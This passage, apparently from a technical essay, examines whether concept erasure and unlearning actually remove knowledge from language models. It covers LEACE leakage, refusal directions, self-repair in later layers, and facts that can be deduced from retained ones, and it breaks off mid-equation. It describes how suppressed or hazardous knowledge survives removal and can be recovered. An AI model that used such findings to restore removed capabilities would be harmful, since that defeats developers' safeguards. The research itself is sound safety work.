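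$$(z,\,0) - (z/2,\,z/2) = (z/2,\,-z/2)$$

The first number is still positive for Paris and negative for Rome, so a linear predictor can identify the city without error. This does not contradict the theorem. The two cues always agreed in the fitting data, so it was impossible to tell from those data that they use separate coordinates.

Whether the model itself would still answer correctly depends on how later layers read the activation. A layer that adds $a$ and $b$ gets zero from $(z/2, -z/2)$, so for that layer the erasure works even on a cue the developer never tested alone. A layer that reads only $a$ gets the right signal at half strength. On a landmark prompt, whose activation becomes $(-z/2, z/2)$, the same layer gets evidence for the wrong city. Theory alone can't determine which of these would happen in a real model.

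This example supports Premise 2, but a developer who knows about both cues can fix the problem by deleting both coordinates, which removes two dimensions. The problem remains for cues the developer hasn't thought of.

### Leakage within groups

A mixed fitting set does not solve the problem. If half the prompts mention only a river and half mention only a landmark, the class averages again differ along $(1,1)$. After the deletion, river prompts give $(z/2,-z/2)$ and landmark prompts give $(-z/2,z/2)$. An activation of $(1/2,-1/2)$ is then equally likely to come from a river prompt about Paris or a landmark prompt about Rome, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can identify the city better than chance from the activation alone. But a predictor that also knows which kind of cue the prompt used can recover the city every time, and a language model can get that information from the words of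 the prompt.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and prove that it is often unavoidable. Let $T$ be a two-valued label that the edited activations should still predict, such as whether a text is about virology. Let $p_t$ be the share of all examples that fall in group $t$, meaning those with $T=t$. Within that group, let $c_t$ be the covariance between the activation and the concept $Z$, $m_t$ the average activation, and $h_t$ the share of examples that have the concept. Then

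$$\text{Cov}(X',Z) = p_0 c_0 + p_1 c_1 + p_0\,p_1\,(h_1-h_0)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the activations still differ on average between the two groups, and the concept is more common in one group than in the other, the last term is not zero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so the concept remains linearly readable within at least one group.

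He and colleagues ran their main test on 19,237 chest X-rays. The useful label was a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two were correlated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a random image with a tube above a random image without one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

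After LEACE erased the tube concept, a linear predictor of the tube scored exactly 0.5 when trained and tested on the fitting data. A stronger attack on new images scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that knowing the diagnosis alone would give, so neither check revealed a problem. Yet among images with the same diagnosis, a predictor could still detect the tube, and its AUROC fell only from 0.870 before erasure to 0.771 after. Erasure also lowered a linear predictor's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731.

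He and colleagues also propose a variant that erases the concept within each group. It raised the linear score for the collapsed lung back to 0.865, with about the same leakage within groups (0.767). In the river and landmark example, this variant would correctly delete both coordinates. But the developer has to label the groups in advance, so the variant helps only with distinctions someone has already identified.

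Hazardous virology is strongly associated with virology in general, so I expect the theorem to matter here. An eraser meant to hide the hazard from every linear predictor must either suppress the linear signal for virology or leave the hazard partly readable from it. RMU's steep losses on MMLU's virology questions look like the first outcome, though RMU is a different kind of method and the theorem does not cover it directly.

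### New data and nonlinear predictors

A developer can only estimate the true class averages. Jin and colleagues measured the effect of estimation error in an artificial case with 1,024 dimensions, where the concept depended on a single coordinate and deleting that coordinate would have removed it completely. They estimated the direction from examples, deleted it, and trained a new classifier on fresh data. The new classifier's AUROC was 0.881 when they used 100 examples for the estimate and 0.572 when they used 8,000. All of the remaining information came from estimation error, since there was no second copy of the concept. A concept's survival after one deletion is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless the experimenter has ruled out a poor estimate.

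Nonlinear predictors are a more serious problem. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 0 for Paris and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for Rome. The average is zero for both cities, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, but a nonlinear predictor can identify the city by squaring the number.

The gap between linear and nonlinear predictors is also wide in real representations. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. Linear predictors scored 0.5 on the fitting data. On new photographs they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, a small leak, while a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Language models contain nonlinear layers, so it isn't clear that blocking linear predictors is enough. But Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode features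 in linear subspaces, which may make linear erasure sufficient for many purposes.

Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose a predictor gives every Rome example a score of 0, nine out of ten Paris examples a score of 1, and the remaining Paris examples a score of −9. The average score is 0 for both cities, so the erasure condition holds. If the cities are equally common, answering "Paris" whenever the score is above 0.5 is still right 95% of the time. Benchmarks such as WMDP measure accuracy, so linear guardedness does not by itself imply that a model will score at chance.

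Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, go beyond matching averages and look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations as similar as possible across the classes. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes the concept more thoroughly but loses more other information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say no single setting is best. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

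### Other tokens and later layers

An eraser edits one vector at a time. If the developer fits it only to the last token of each prompt, the activations at "Seine" or "Tiber" are unchanged, and attention in a later layer can copy the city from there. The developer can instead erase the concept at every position. If each position's activation then has zero covariance with the concept, so does the full set, and even a linear predictor that takes all positions as input fails on the fitting data. But attention multiplies activations together, so the model is not limited to linear combinations.

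Later layers can also compute the concept again. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT at one layer at a time. Erasing it before layer 8 affected the model's predictions only mildly, while erasing it at layer 11 hurt them most. They take this to mean that the model relies on part of speech mainly in layer 11. However, after an early erasure, later layers may have worked out the part of speech again from redundant cues in the neighboring words. Erasing the concept at a single layer can't distinguish between these two explanations.

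Erasing the concept at every layer avoids this problem, but the developer has to fit the erasers in order. An edit at layer 5 changes the activations that reach layer 6, so an eraser fitted to layer 6 of the original model may no longer match the activations it receives. In a procedure they call concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations on, fit the next eraser to the activations that result, and so on through the last layer. When they scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA-7B, the model's average loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

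The damage was worse in Pythia-12B, where the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66 bits. Part of speech is basic to language, so some damage is to be expected, and scrubbing a narrower concept might do much less. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts.

### How much information perfect erasure must destroy

If linear erasure is too weak, one could demand that the edited activation contain no information about the concept at all. *Fundamental limits* of this demand come from information theory. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the bound, with $X$ for the original activation, $X'$ for the edited one and $I$ for the number of bits that two quantities share:

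$$I(X';Z)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X';X) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

Suppose a model has 16 equally likely activations, eight for Paris and eight for Rome. An activation carries four bits, one of which is the city, so a perfect eraser can keep at most three. It can reach that limit by pairing each Paris activation with a Rome activation and mapping both to the same output. An eraser that keeps 3.5 bits must leave at least half a bit about the city.

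This is fairly encouraging, because only the concept itself has to be lost. However, the derivation assumes a finite set of activations, each belonging to exactly one class, and the limit may not be achievable when the classes don't pair up neatly. The three bits that survive also need not be the ones the model uses to answer harmless questions, since bits measure the amount of information and not its usefulness. A harmless fact that is itself evidence about the city can't survive intact.

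### When two directions overlap

Suppose unit vectors $u$ and $v$ represent ordinary virology and hazardous virology, and their dot product is $r$. If $r=0$, the vectors are orthogonal, so deleting $v$ leaves $u$ unchanged. If $r=0.9$, deleting $v$ also removes most of $u$, leaving a vector of length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 0.44.

A linear map that reads and subtracts along different directions can do better. It can send $v$ to zero while keeping $u$ exactly as it was, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that this has a price. Write $u$ as a part along $v$ and a part along a unit vector $s$ at right angles to it:

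$$u = r\,v + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;s$$

If the map $P$ satisfies $Pv=0$ and $Pu=u$, then all of $u$ has to come from the second part, so $Ps = u/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The map therefore stretches $s$ by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

No map that meets both conditions can have a smaller maximum amplification. The factor is 1.15 at $r=0.5$, about 2.3 at $r=0.9$ and about 7.1 at $r=0.99$. At $r=1$ the two conditions contradict each other, and no linear map can separate the features.

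Amplification is collateral damage because the map stretches everything that lies along $s$, including noise and parts of unrelated features. A developer can avoid amplifying anything, but then loses some of $u$. When $r=0.9$, the same proof implies that removing $v$ completely without amplification must change $u$ by at least 56% of its length.

Transforming the representation before erasing a concept may reduce its overlap with other concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure interference between two concepts by how much harder one becomes to read after LEACE erases the other. They then train a transformation to disentangle the concepts before erasing one. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples rose by 21.89 points on average, with a similar amount of leakage. They edited representations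 extracted from a model, so it remains open whether a language model would still work with such a transformation between its layers.

### Hidden features in a small network

Samanta and colleagues also tested what happens when training suppresses a feature that shares its direction with another. Their network compressed 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. Features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions, so no linear edit could separate them. LEACE reduced detection of B to chance (AUROC 0.502) but more than doubled the reconstruction error for A.

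Training the network's output stage to keep B's output small, with the compression stage frozen, gave a similar score for B (0.504) and left A unharmed. The output stage is nonlinear because it sets negative values to zero, which lets it suppress B's output without deleting the shared direction. The information about B was still there. Across 100 such networks, restoring one number in the output stage to its earlier value raised the average AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

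Another intervention increased B's output without restoring the ability to detect B. The output was larger for inputs without B than for inputs with it, and its AUROC was 0.159, far below guessing. An experimenter who checked only whether B's output returned would have counted this as a recovery. The same mistake is possible with a language model that starts giving confident answers again after unlearning, so a recovery test needs prompts for which the old answer would be wrong.

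When training could also change the compression stage, B almost disappeared. The length of its contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the same number had no effect (0.501), and linear predictors scored close to chance at 0.511. Nonlinear predictors based on decision trees still detected a trace of B, scoring 0.722 compared with 0.931 before suppression, but adding a modest amount of noise to the four compressed numbers lowered their score to 0.502.

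Most of this weakening happened without any penalty on B. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution to 0.0025, because B interfered with their reconstruction and did nothing to help it. This favors removal, because it suggests that training on a retain set alone could gradually remove an unwanted feature. But in these networks B was statistically independent of everything the network had to retain. Hazardous knowledge is related to the harmless knowledge around it, so training on the retain set may reward a model for keeping some of the hazardous knowledge. The networks were also tiny, and Samanta and colleagues say that their results don't establish that language models behave the same way.

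## Several directions and backup computation inside the network

A network that compresses everything into four numbers has little room for redundancy, but a language model has thousands of dimensions at each of several dozen layers. Information deleted from one direction could therefore survive along another, or a later layer could recompute it from what remains. If either commonly happens, Premise 3, that other cues reach the output by routes the removal doesn't affect, is much more plausible.

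### How many directions one behavior has

Researchers have counted directions most carefully for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests. An earlier group had traced refusal to a single direction, so it was a natural case for testing whether one concept corresponds to one direction.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model. The categories included dangerous requests, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. They estimated a direction for each category by the usual difference of averages, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.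 When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, deleting one leaves the other with 87% of its length.

So refusal isn't one direction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is 11 separate things. Suppose the cosine were exactly 0.5 for every pair. The single direction that best summarizes all 11 would then account for

$$\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5}{11} = \frac{6}{11} \approx 55\%$$

of their total squared length, and ten further directions would share the rest equally. There would be a large common part and a lot of variation around it. Joad and colleagues found something like this when they broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

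The common part probably also explains why pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model declined more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Pushing along any direction that overlaps with the common part also pushes along the common part, so finding many directions that work is weak evidence of many mechanisms.

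Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions that control refusal and found sets of up to five at right angles to one another in all the models they tested. Mixtures of these directions with positive weights also controlled refusal, so the directions that control refusal fill a cone. However, directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. When the researchers ablated one of two perpendicular directions, later layers expressed the other more weakly, because those layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. They therefore looked for directions that keep nearly the same strength at every layer when another is ablated, and they still found several. This is decent evidence that more than one mechanism can produce the same behavior.

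In one model family, larger models also supported cones with more dimensions. If knowledge follows the same trend, it will be harder to remove from larger models. However, larger models share more features between languages, which would suggest that removal gets easier.

Knowledge may well differ from refusal. Refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, and refusals of very different requests open with similar words, so the signals behind them may converge. Virology has thousands of different answers, so hiding the correct one can take far more directions. A single fact, such as the location of a tower, is much narrower than refusal and may need fewer. Ablating a refusal direction also changes how a model uses its information but leaves that information in place. The refusal results make it plausible that one label can cover several directions, but there is no reason to expect that knowledge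 would also involve five.

### Deleting biology features

An early attempt to locate hazardous knowledge itself used sparse autoencoders. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, identified biology-related features in two small Gemma models and tested the models on the biology questions of WMDP. Setting a feature to zero, the closest equivalent of direction ablation, was ineffective. Forcing a single feature to a negative value made the models fail some of the questions, with little harm outside biology. Intervening on several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as bad as RMU's.

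Zeroing may have failed because other features carried the same information, or because the autoencoder had captured only part of the model's knowledge. Setting a feature to a negative value does more than delete it, since it adds a signal the model doesn't normally produce. The questions the models then failed may not have depended on that feature alone. The study used early autoencoders and models with about two billion parameters, so it is more useful as history than as evidence about current tools.

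In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found that much of RMU's effect came from a single added direction and that part of it lay deeper.

### Later layers that compensate

A later layer may also compensate for what an earlier one has lost. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the cases they illustrated, a later attention layer contributed substantially more, partly making up for the loss, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed.

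The late MLP layers changed as well. In the intact model, many of them lowered the preferred word's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. An attention layer that supplies more of the answer might be a backup, but weaker suppression by an MLP layer doesn't count as one, because the layer need not hold a copy of anything.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They used several model families and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

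$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, the model might overcompensate on one word and barely compensate on the next.

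Some of the effect comes from rescaling. Before a model turns its running total into word scores, it divides the total by a measure of the total's length. Suppose the total is $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, and the answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. Deleting a component that contributed $(3, 0)$ leaves $(3, 8)$, whose length is about 8.54. The score is now about 0.35, but it would be 0.30 if the divisor had stayed at 10. Rescaling therefore recovers about a sixth of the loss, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

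### Why an OR gate hides its branches

A network can also withstand an ablation without any of its remaining parts changing, if both branches of an OR gate are always running. The two branches together produce the whole output, but an experimenter who ablates them one at a time will see no change either time and could easily conclude that neither matters.

Ablating branches in pairs would expose the gate, but even GPT-2 Small, with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a gate with three branches would require testing triples. Chen and colleagues avoid this by running the experiment in reverse. They start with an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, so both branches are off, and then restore one branch at a time. Restoring either one turns the output on, so the method detects both. In GPT-2 Small, the branches of the OR gates they found almost always came from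 components with the same function, as you would expect of backups. But OR gates contributed much less to the output than connections whose effects add up.

An OR gate threatens removal mainly when the developer's test prompts don't activate one of its branches. If the prompts activate both branches and the removal blocks only one, the model will still answer correctly, and the developer will notice that the removal was incomplete.

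It is hard to establish whether different prompts really use different branches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, meaning small sets of connections that reproduce a behavior, from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, but the words ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, so the difference did not show that the models had separate machinery for each group. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

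The researchers also trained small networks that did use separate components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. So their negative result for copying is probably not caused by a flaw in the tests. Two cues whose circuits look different may still depend on one mechanism, and if they do, removing that mechanism could work for both. However, copying a word is much simpler than recalling a fact, and may be unusually easy to do with a single mechanism.

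### Rebuilding a deleted direction

The clearest case of re-derivation comes from looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, so a later pass can restore what an earlier one lost. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, runs each layer once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports experiments on two looped models and an ordinary one. The most informative was Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times and is trained to have a usable prediction at the end of every loop.

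For each layer, Wang and Reid estimated the direction in which a small change would most raise a given word's score later in the computation, averaging over 1,000 passages of text. They took prompts that the model answered correctly and ablated the direction for the concept the question depended on, such as France in a question about its capital. They did this at every token position in a band of middle layers and counted how many answers stayed correct.

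A second version of the experiment deleted ten directions instead of one, choosing the ten word directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and position. The table shows how many correct answers stayed correct. "Early only" means the second loop in Ouro and the second of three stretches of computation in Huginn, the other looped model. "Throughout" means loops two to four in Ouro, all three stretches in Huginn, and the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer.

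| Ablation by Wang and Reid | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) | Qwen (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's direction, early only | 42 | 28 | not tested |
| Concept's direction, throughout | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| Ten directions, early only | 6 | 27 | not tested |
| Ten directions, throughout | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Unrelated word's direction, throughout | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| Ten random words' directions, throughout | 37 | 26 | 35 |

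Ouro kept all 42 answers when Wang and Reid deleted the concept's direction only in the second loop, but lost 12 when they deleted it in every loop from the second on. It lost none when they deleted an unrelated word's direction, so the concept's direction evidently mattered. The most natural explanation is that the third and fourth loops rebuilt what had been deleted in the second.

In a companion experiment, Wang and Reid observed the rebuilding as it happened. They replaced one concept with another inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the concept in loops two to four changed 38% of the answers, while replacing it only in the second loop changed 21%. When the second-loop replacement failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh among all possible next words at the end of that loop. By the end of the fourth loop, it had dropped to 44th and the original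 answer was back in first place.

Ouro recovered much less from the ten-direction deletion, keeping 6 of the 42 answers when the deletion was applied in the second loop alone. A version of Ouro with further training on reasoning gave almost the same results, keeping 97% of its answers after the narrow early deletion and 11% after the ten-direction one.

The ten deleted directions are those that best summarize the whole activation, not copies of one concept, so deleting them may also remove the rest of the question. The contrast between 42 and 6 therefore doesn't show that Ouro stores a concept along ten directions. The random-word control deletes the same number of directions but probably less of the activity, since randomly chosen words are likely to summarize an activation badly. A safer interpretation is that later loops can use the surrounding information to rebuild what a narrow deletion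 removes, but fail once enough of that information is gone.

In Huginn, such material can come from the encoded prompt. The model runs a block of four layers 16 times and receives the encoded prompt afresh on each pass. When Wang and Reid confined the deletion to the earlier stretch, 27 of 28 answers survived even with ten directions deleted. In another test, they switched the encoded prompt for a different one partway through. The final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 configurations, including those with the switch at the twelfth pass. Deleting what the model has inferred from a cue has only a temporary effect while the cue keeps coming in.

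The results for Qwen, the ordinary transformer, are weaker. It has no loops, and Wang and Reid didn't try an early-only ablation on it, so the experiment can't show whether its later layers rebuild anything. Deleting the concept's direction throughout the middle layers left 26 of 36 answers, and deleting ten directions still left 23. Perhaps Qwen spreads the information more widely than Ouro does. The ten word directions may also have missed most of the relevant activity, because even 50 accounted for only 4.3% of the variation in Qwen's activations, compared with 21.5% in Ouro.

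### Opposition that an ablation releases

Some apparent self-repair may not be a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that certain components oppose a model's main signal all the time. When the signal is deleted, these components have nothing to oppose, so the output falls by less than expected and a backup appears to have compensated for the loss.

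Their experiments used four open models that judged simple statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of its preference for the correct verdict. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact and had the opposite verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the main neurons to a range of values on a scale they call the dose, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much another component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and found that within this range the contribution follows a straight line:

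$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −2 in the intact model, which works against the correct verdict, and 0 once the main neuron is at the halfway point. An experimenter who compares only these two states will record a gain of 2 and may credit the component with rescuing the answer, when it has only stopped working against it.

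A series of doses can distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on when something breaks, which a single deletion can't, because a switch would produce a step instead of a line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's contribution at three doses and used it to predict the contribution at two others. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit in GPT-2 Small where researchers had first reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

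The dose scale shows a separate problem with setting values to zero. Suppose the main neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. The halfway point is 4, so for the true statement a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $v - 4$. The original value of 5 is a dose of 1, and zero is a dose of −4. Zeroing this neuron therefore reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, instead of removing it. Ordinary direction ablation also sets a component to zero, so it can have the same problem unless the two classes lie evenly on either side of zero. LEACE avoids this in the balanced two-class case by moving the component to its average.

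This is a good reason to distrust claims of backup that rest on a single ablation, and the late MLP layers in the Hydra experiments look a lot like counterweights. But the critique covers only one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their outputs favored or suppressed words related to truth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of causes may differ a lot between tasks.

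The critique also doesn't explain Ouro's recovery. A counterweight can reduce a loss, but it can't supply the deleted information, and in Ouro the original answer returned to first place over two further loops. Even in the true-or-false task, the four models still kept 43% to 47% of their preference for the correct verdict when the main neurons were set to their values for the opposite one, so something else in the network must have been carrying the right answer.

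### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a backup and didn't find one. They studied how models distinguish people from things when completing a sentence. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a sensible next word is "engineer", while after "The bridge was flooded by the" it is "storm". They ranked the connections between components by importance for this distinction in four models, the largest of which has about four billion parameters.

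They then replaced the signals on the 20 most important connections with the signals from the other sentence. On their scale, 1 means the model's preference is the same as before, and 0 means it behaves as if given the other verb. The scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. No other set of 20 connections they tried brought the score below 0.58. Next, they excluded the top 20 connections and searched the rest of the network for a circuit that could do the same job. The best candidate scored 0.056. When they excluded the whole original circuit, the best scored 0.0004.

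These are strong negative results. If a second route had carried half of the signal and the two simply added up, the score after the first replacement would have been about 0.5. The distinction depends heavily on 20 connections, which would help a developer who wanted to remove it.

However, the search could have missed a backup that exists in the intact model. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the MLP in the first layer, and later components rely on that layer's output. Corrupting the signal there could therefore disable a backup along with the main route. Punzo and colleagues also point out that their method looks for compact circuits and could miss redundancy spread over many components.

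The circuits also did not account for everything the models could do. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the kind of completion, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits alone were right 5% to 52% of the time. They conclude that other parts of the models handle other aspects of animacy. A circuit running in isolation may fail for other reasons, such as lacking some general machinery that the new sentences need. But if their explanation is right, a removal fitted to the original sentences would leave those other parts intact, as premise 3 requires.

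### Where premise 3 holds

The looped models give premise 3 its best support, and that support applies to a removal that acts at one stage while later stages can still read the cue or other related material. The premise is weaker against a removal that acts throughout the network. When the narrow deletion was repeated in every later loop, Ouro lost 12 of the 42 answers it had otherwise kept. This favors ablating a direction at every layer, although Ouro still kept the other 30 answers, either because the concept also lay along other directions or because the estimated direction was imprecise.

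For ordinary transformers, the evidence for distributed encoding is better than the evidence for active repair. Qwen's surviving answers and the true-or-false models' remaining preference both suggest that information can reach the output by more than one route. Counterweights and rescaling can explain much of the older evidence of self-repair, and the animacy study suggests that some distinctions have no strong backup.

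In almost all of these experiments, researchers keep the task fixed and vary what they delete. Premise 3 concerns the reverse case, where the deletion stays fixed and the user supplies a different cue. The closest thing to a test of this is the animacy circuits' failure on new sentences, but it involves a broad grammatical distinction rather than a fact a developer might want to remove.

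## Facts that can be deduced from other facts

A developer could block every route from a stored fact to the output and still leave the model with other facts that imply it. Under Premise 1, a model can infer the target from any of several cues. When those cues are stored facts, the user doesn't have to put them in the prompt. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. If the model still stores the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it has the information needed to deduce that they are siblings.

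### Deductive closure and supporting paths

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this problem a formal definition. Take the set $K$ of facts that a model knows and a set $R$ of rules, such as "people with the same father are siblings". Apply the rules to the facts, add whatever follows, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the deductive closure, $\Omega(K, R)$. If an unlearning method removes the facts in $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

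$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

Unlearning is superficial when the model has lost $k$ itself but the facts it kept still imply $k$.

A supporting path is a set of retained facts that together imply the target. The target about Ron and Ginny has at least three. One consists of the two facts about Arthur, and another of the matching facts about their mother, Molly. The third consists of the facts that Fred is Ron's brother and that Ginny is Fred's sister. Removing either fact in a path breaks that path, but the developer has to break every path because any one of them is enough to imply the target. These three paths share no facts, so the developer must remove at least three facts besides the target.

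The number of paths alone can overstate redundancy. If twenty paths all depend on Arthur being Ginny's father, removing that one fact breaks all twenty. A better measure is the minimum cut, the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every path. If each fact is a link between two people, then by Menger's theorem the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths from Ron to Ginny that have no facts in common.

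Each removal may also lose a fact the developer wanted to keep. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 and 0.80 in the two facts about Arthur, 0.90 and 0.70 in those about Molly, and 0.85 and 0.60 in those about Fred. If we measure the loss from removing a fact by the model's confidence in it, the cut with the smallest total loss removes the lower-confidence fact from each path, for a loss of $0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.10$. Removing all six facts would give a loss of 4.80.

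The model may also be able to deduce a supporting fact. It could infer that Arthur is Ginny's father from the fact that Ginny is Arthur's daughter, so the developer has to remove both. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, removing one family relationship can therefore require removing more than ten facts.

### Early tests on invented families

That benchmark contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues trained four models on these facts, the largest with eight billion parameters, and then used four unlearning methods to try to remove each of 55 relationships, one at a time. For each attempt they measured recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts the method removed from a minimal set that needed to be removed, and accuracy is the share of other facts that the model still knew.

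No method reached 0.8 on both measures in any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, where accuracy averaged 0.77 once recall had reached 0.8, a loss of about 160 of 700 facts to remove one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the difficulty was in removing the supporting facts as well.

Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because a method that removes four of the five facts in a minimal set, and nothing else, leaves the target deducible. However, these models are old and small, and the larger ones did somewhat better, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

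### Real facts and uncertain knowledge

Relationships in invented families follow exact rules, but one real fact often makes another likely without guaranteeing it, and a model may know a fact only partially. For *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test on YAGO3-10, which contains over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They chose 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tried to remove them with five methods.

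After unlearning, the researchers asked the model about facts that might connect the target fact's subject to its object in at most three steps. They kept a fact if the model answered "Yes" with no more than one bit of uncertainty. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the kept facts implied the target fact. The score is the proportion by which unlearning lowered this rating. They compared it with a direct score, which ignores the supporting facts.

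In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when it also counted the supporting facts. For example, negative preference optimization on Llama scored 0.690 on the direct measure and 0.585 on the measure that included supporting facts, while 93.6% of the model's answers about neighboring facts stayed the same. Some of the largest percentage gaps mean little, however. In one setting the score fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the method had barely removed anything by either measure.

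The gap was small when unlearning was aggressive. One method scored 0.956 directly and 0.904 with the supporting facts included, but only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighboring facts stayed the same. The method had evidently removed the supporting facts along with much of the knowledge around them.

What counts as an inference also matters. In one example, the target fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model still linked B+H Architects to Brookfield Office Properties and still knew that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. Those facts make the target plausible but don't imply it, since companies own many buildings by many architects. Three PhD students who rated 50 cases largely agreed with o4-mini, so its ratings are probably a fair measure of what a person would guess. They are a less certain measure of what the model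 could deduce after unlearning, because o4-mini did the reasoning.

### Cutting the supporting paths

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turned the minimum cut into an unlearning method. Let $u(t)$ be the treated model's confidence in a fact $t$, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of supporting paths under consideration. Since a path needs all its facts, its strength is that of its weakest one. The method achieves deep unlearning of the target $e$ at a threshold $\gamma$ when

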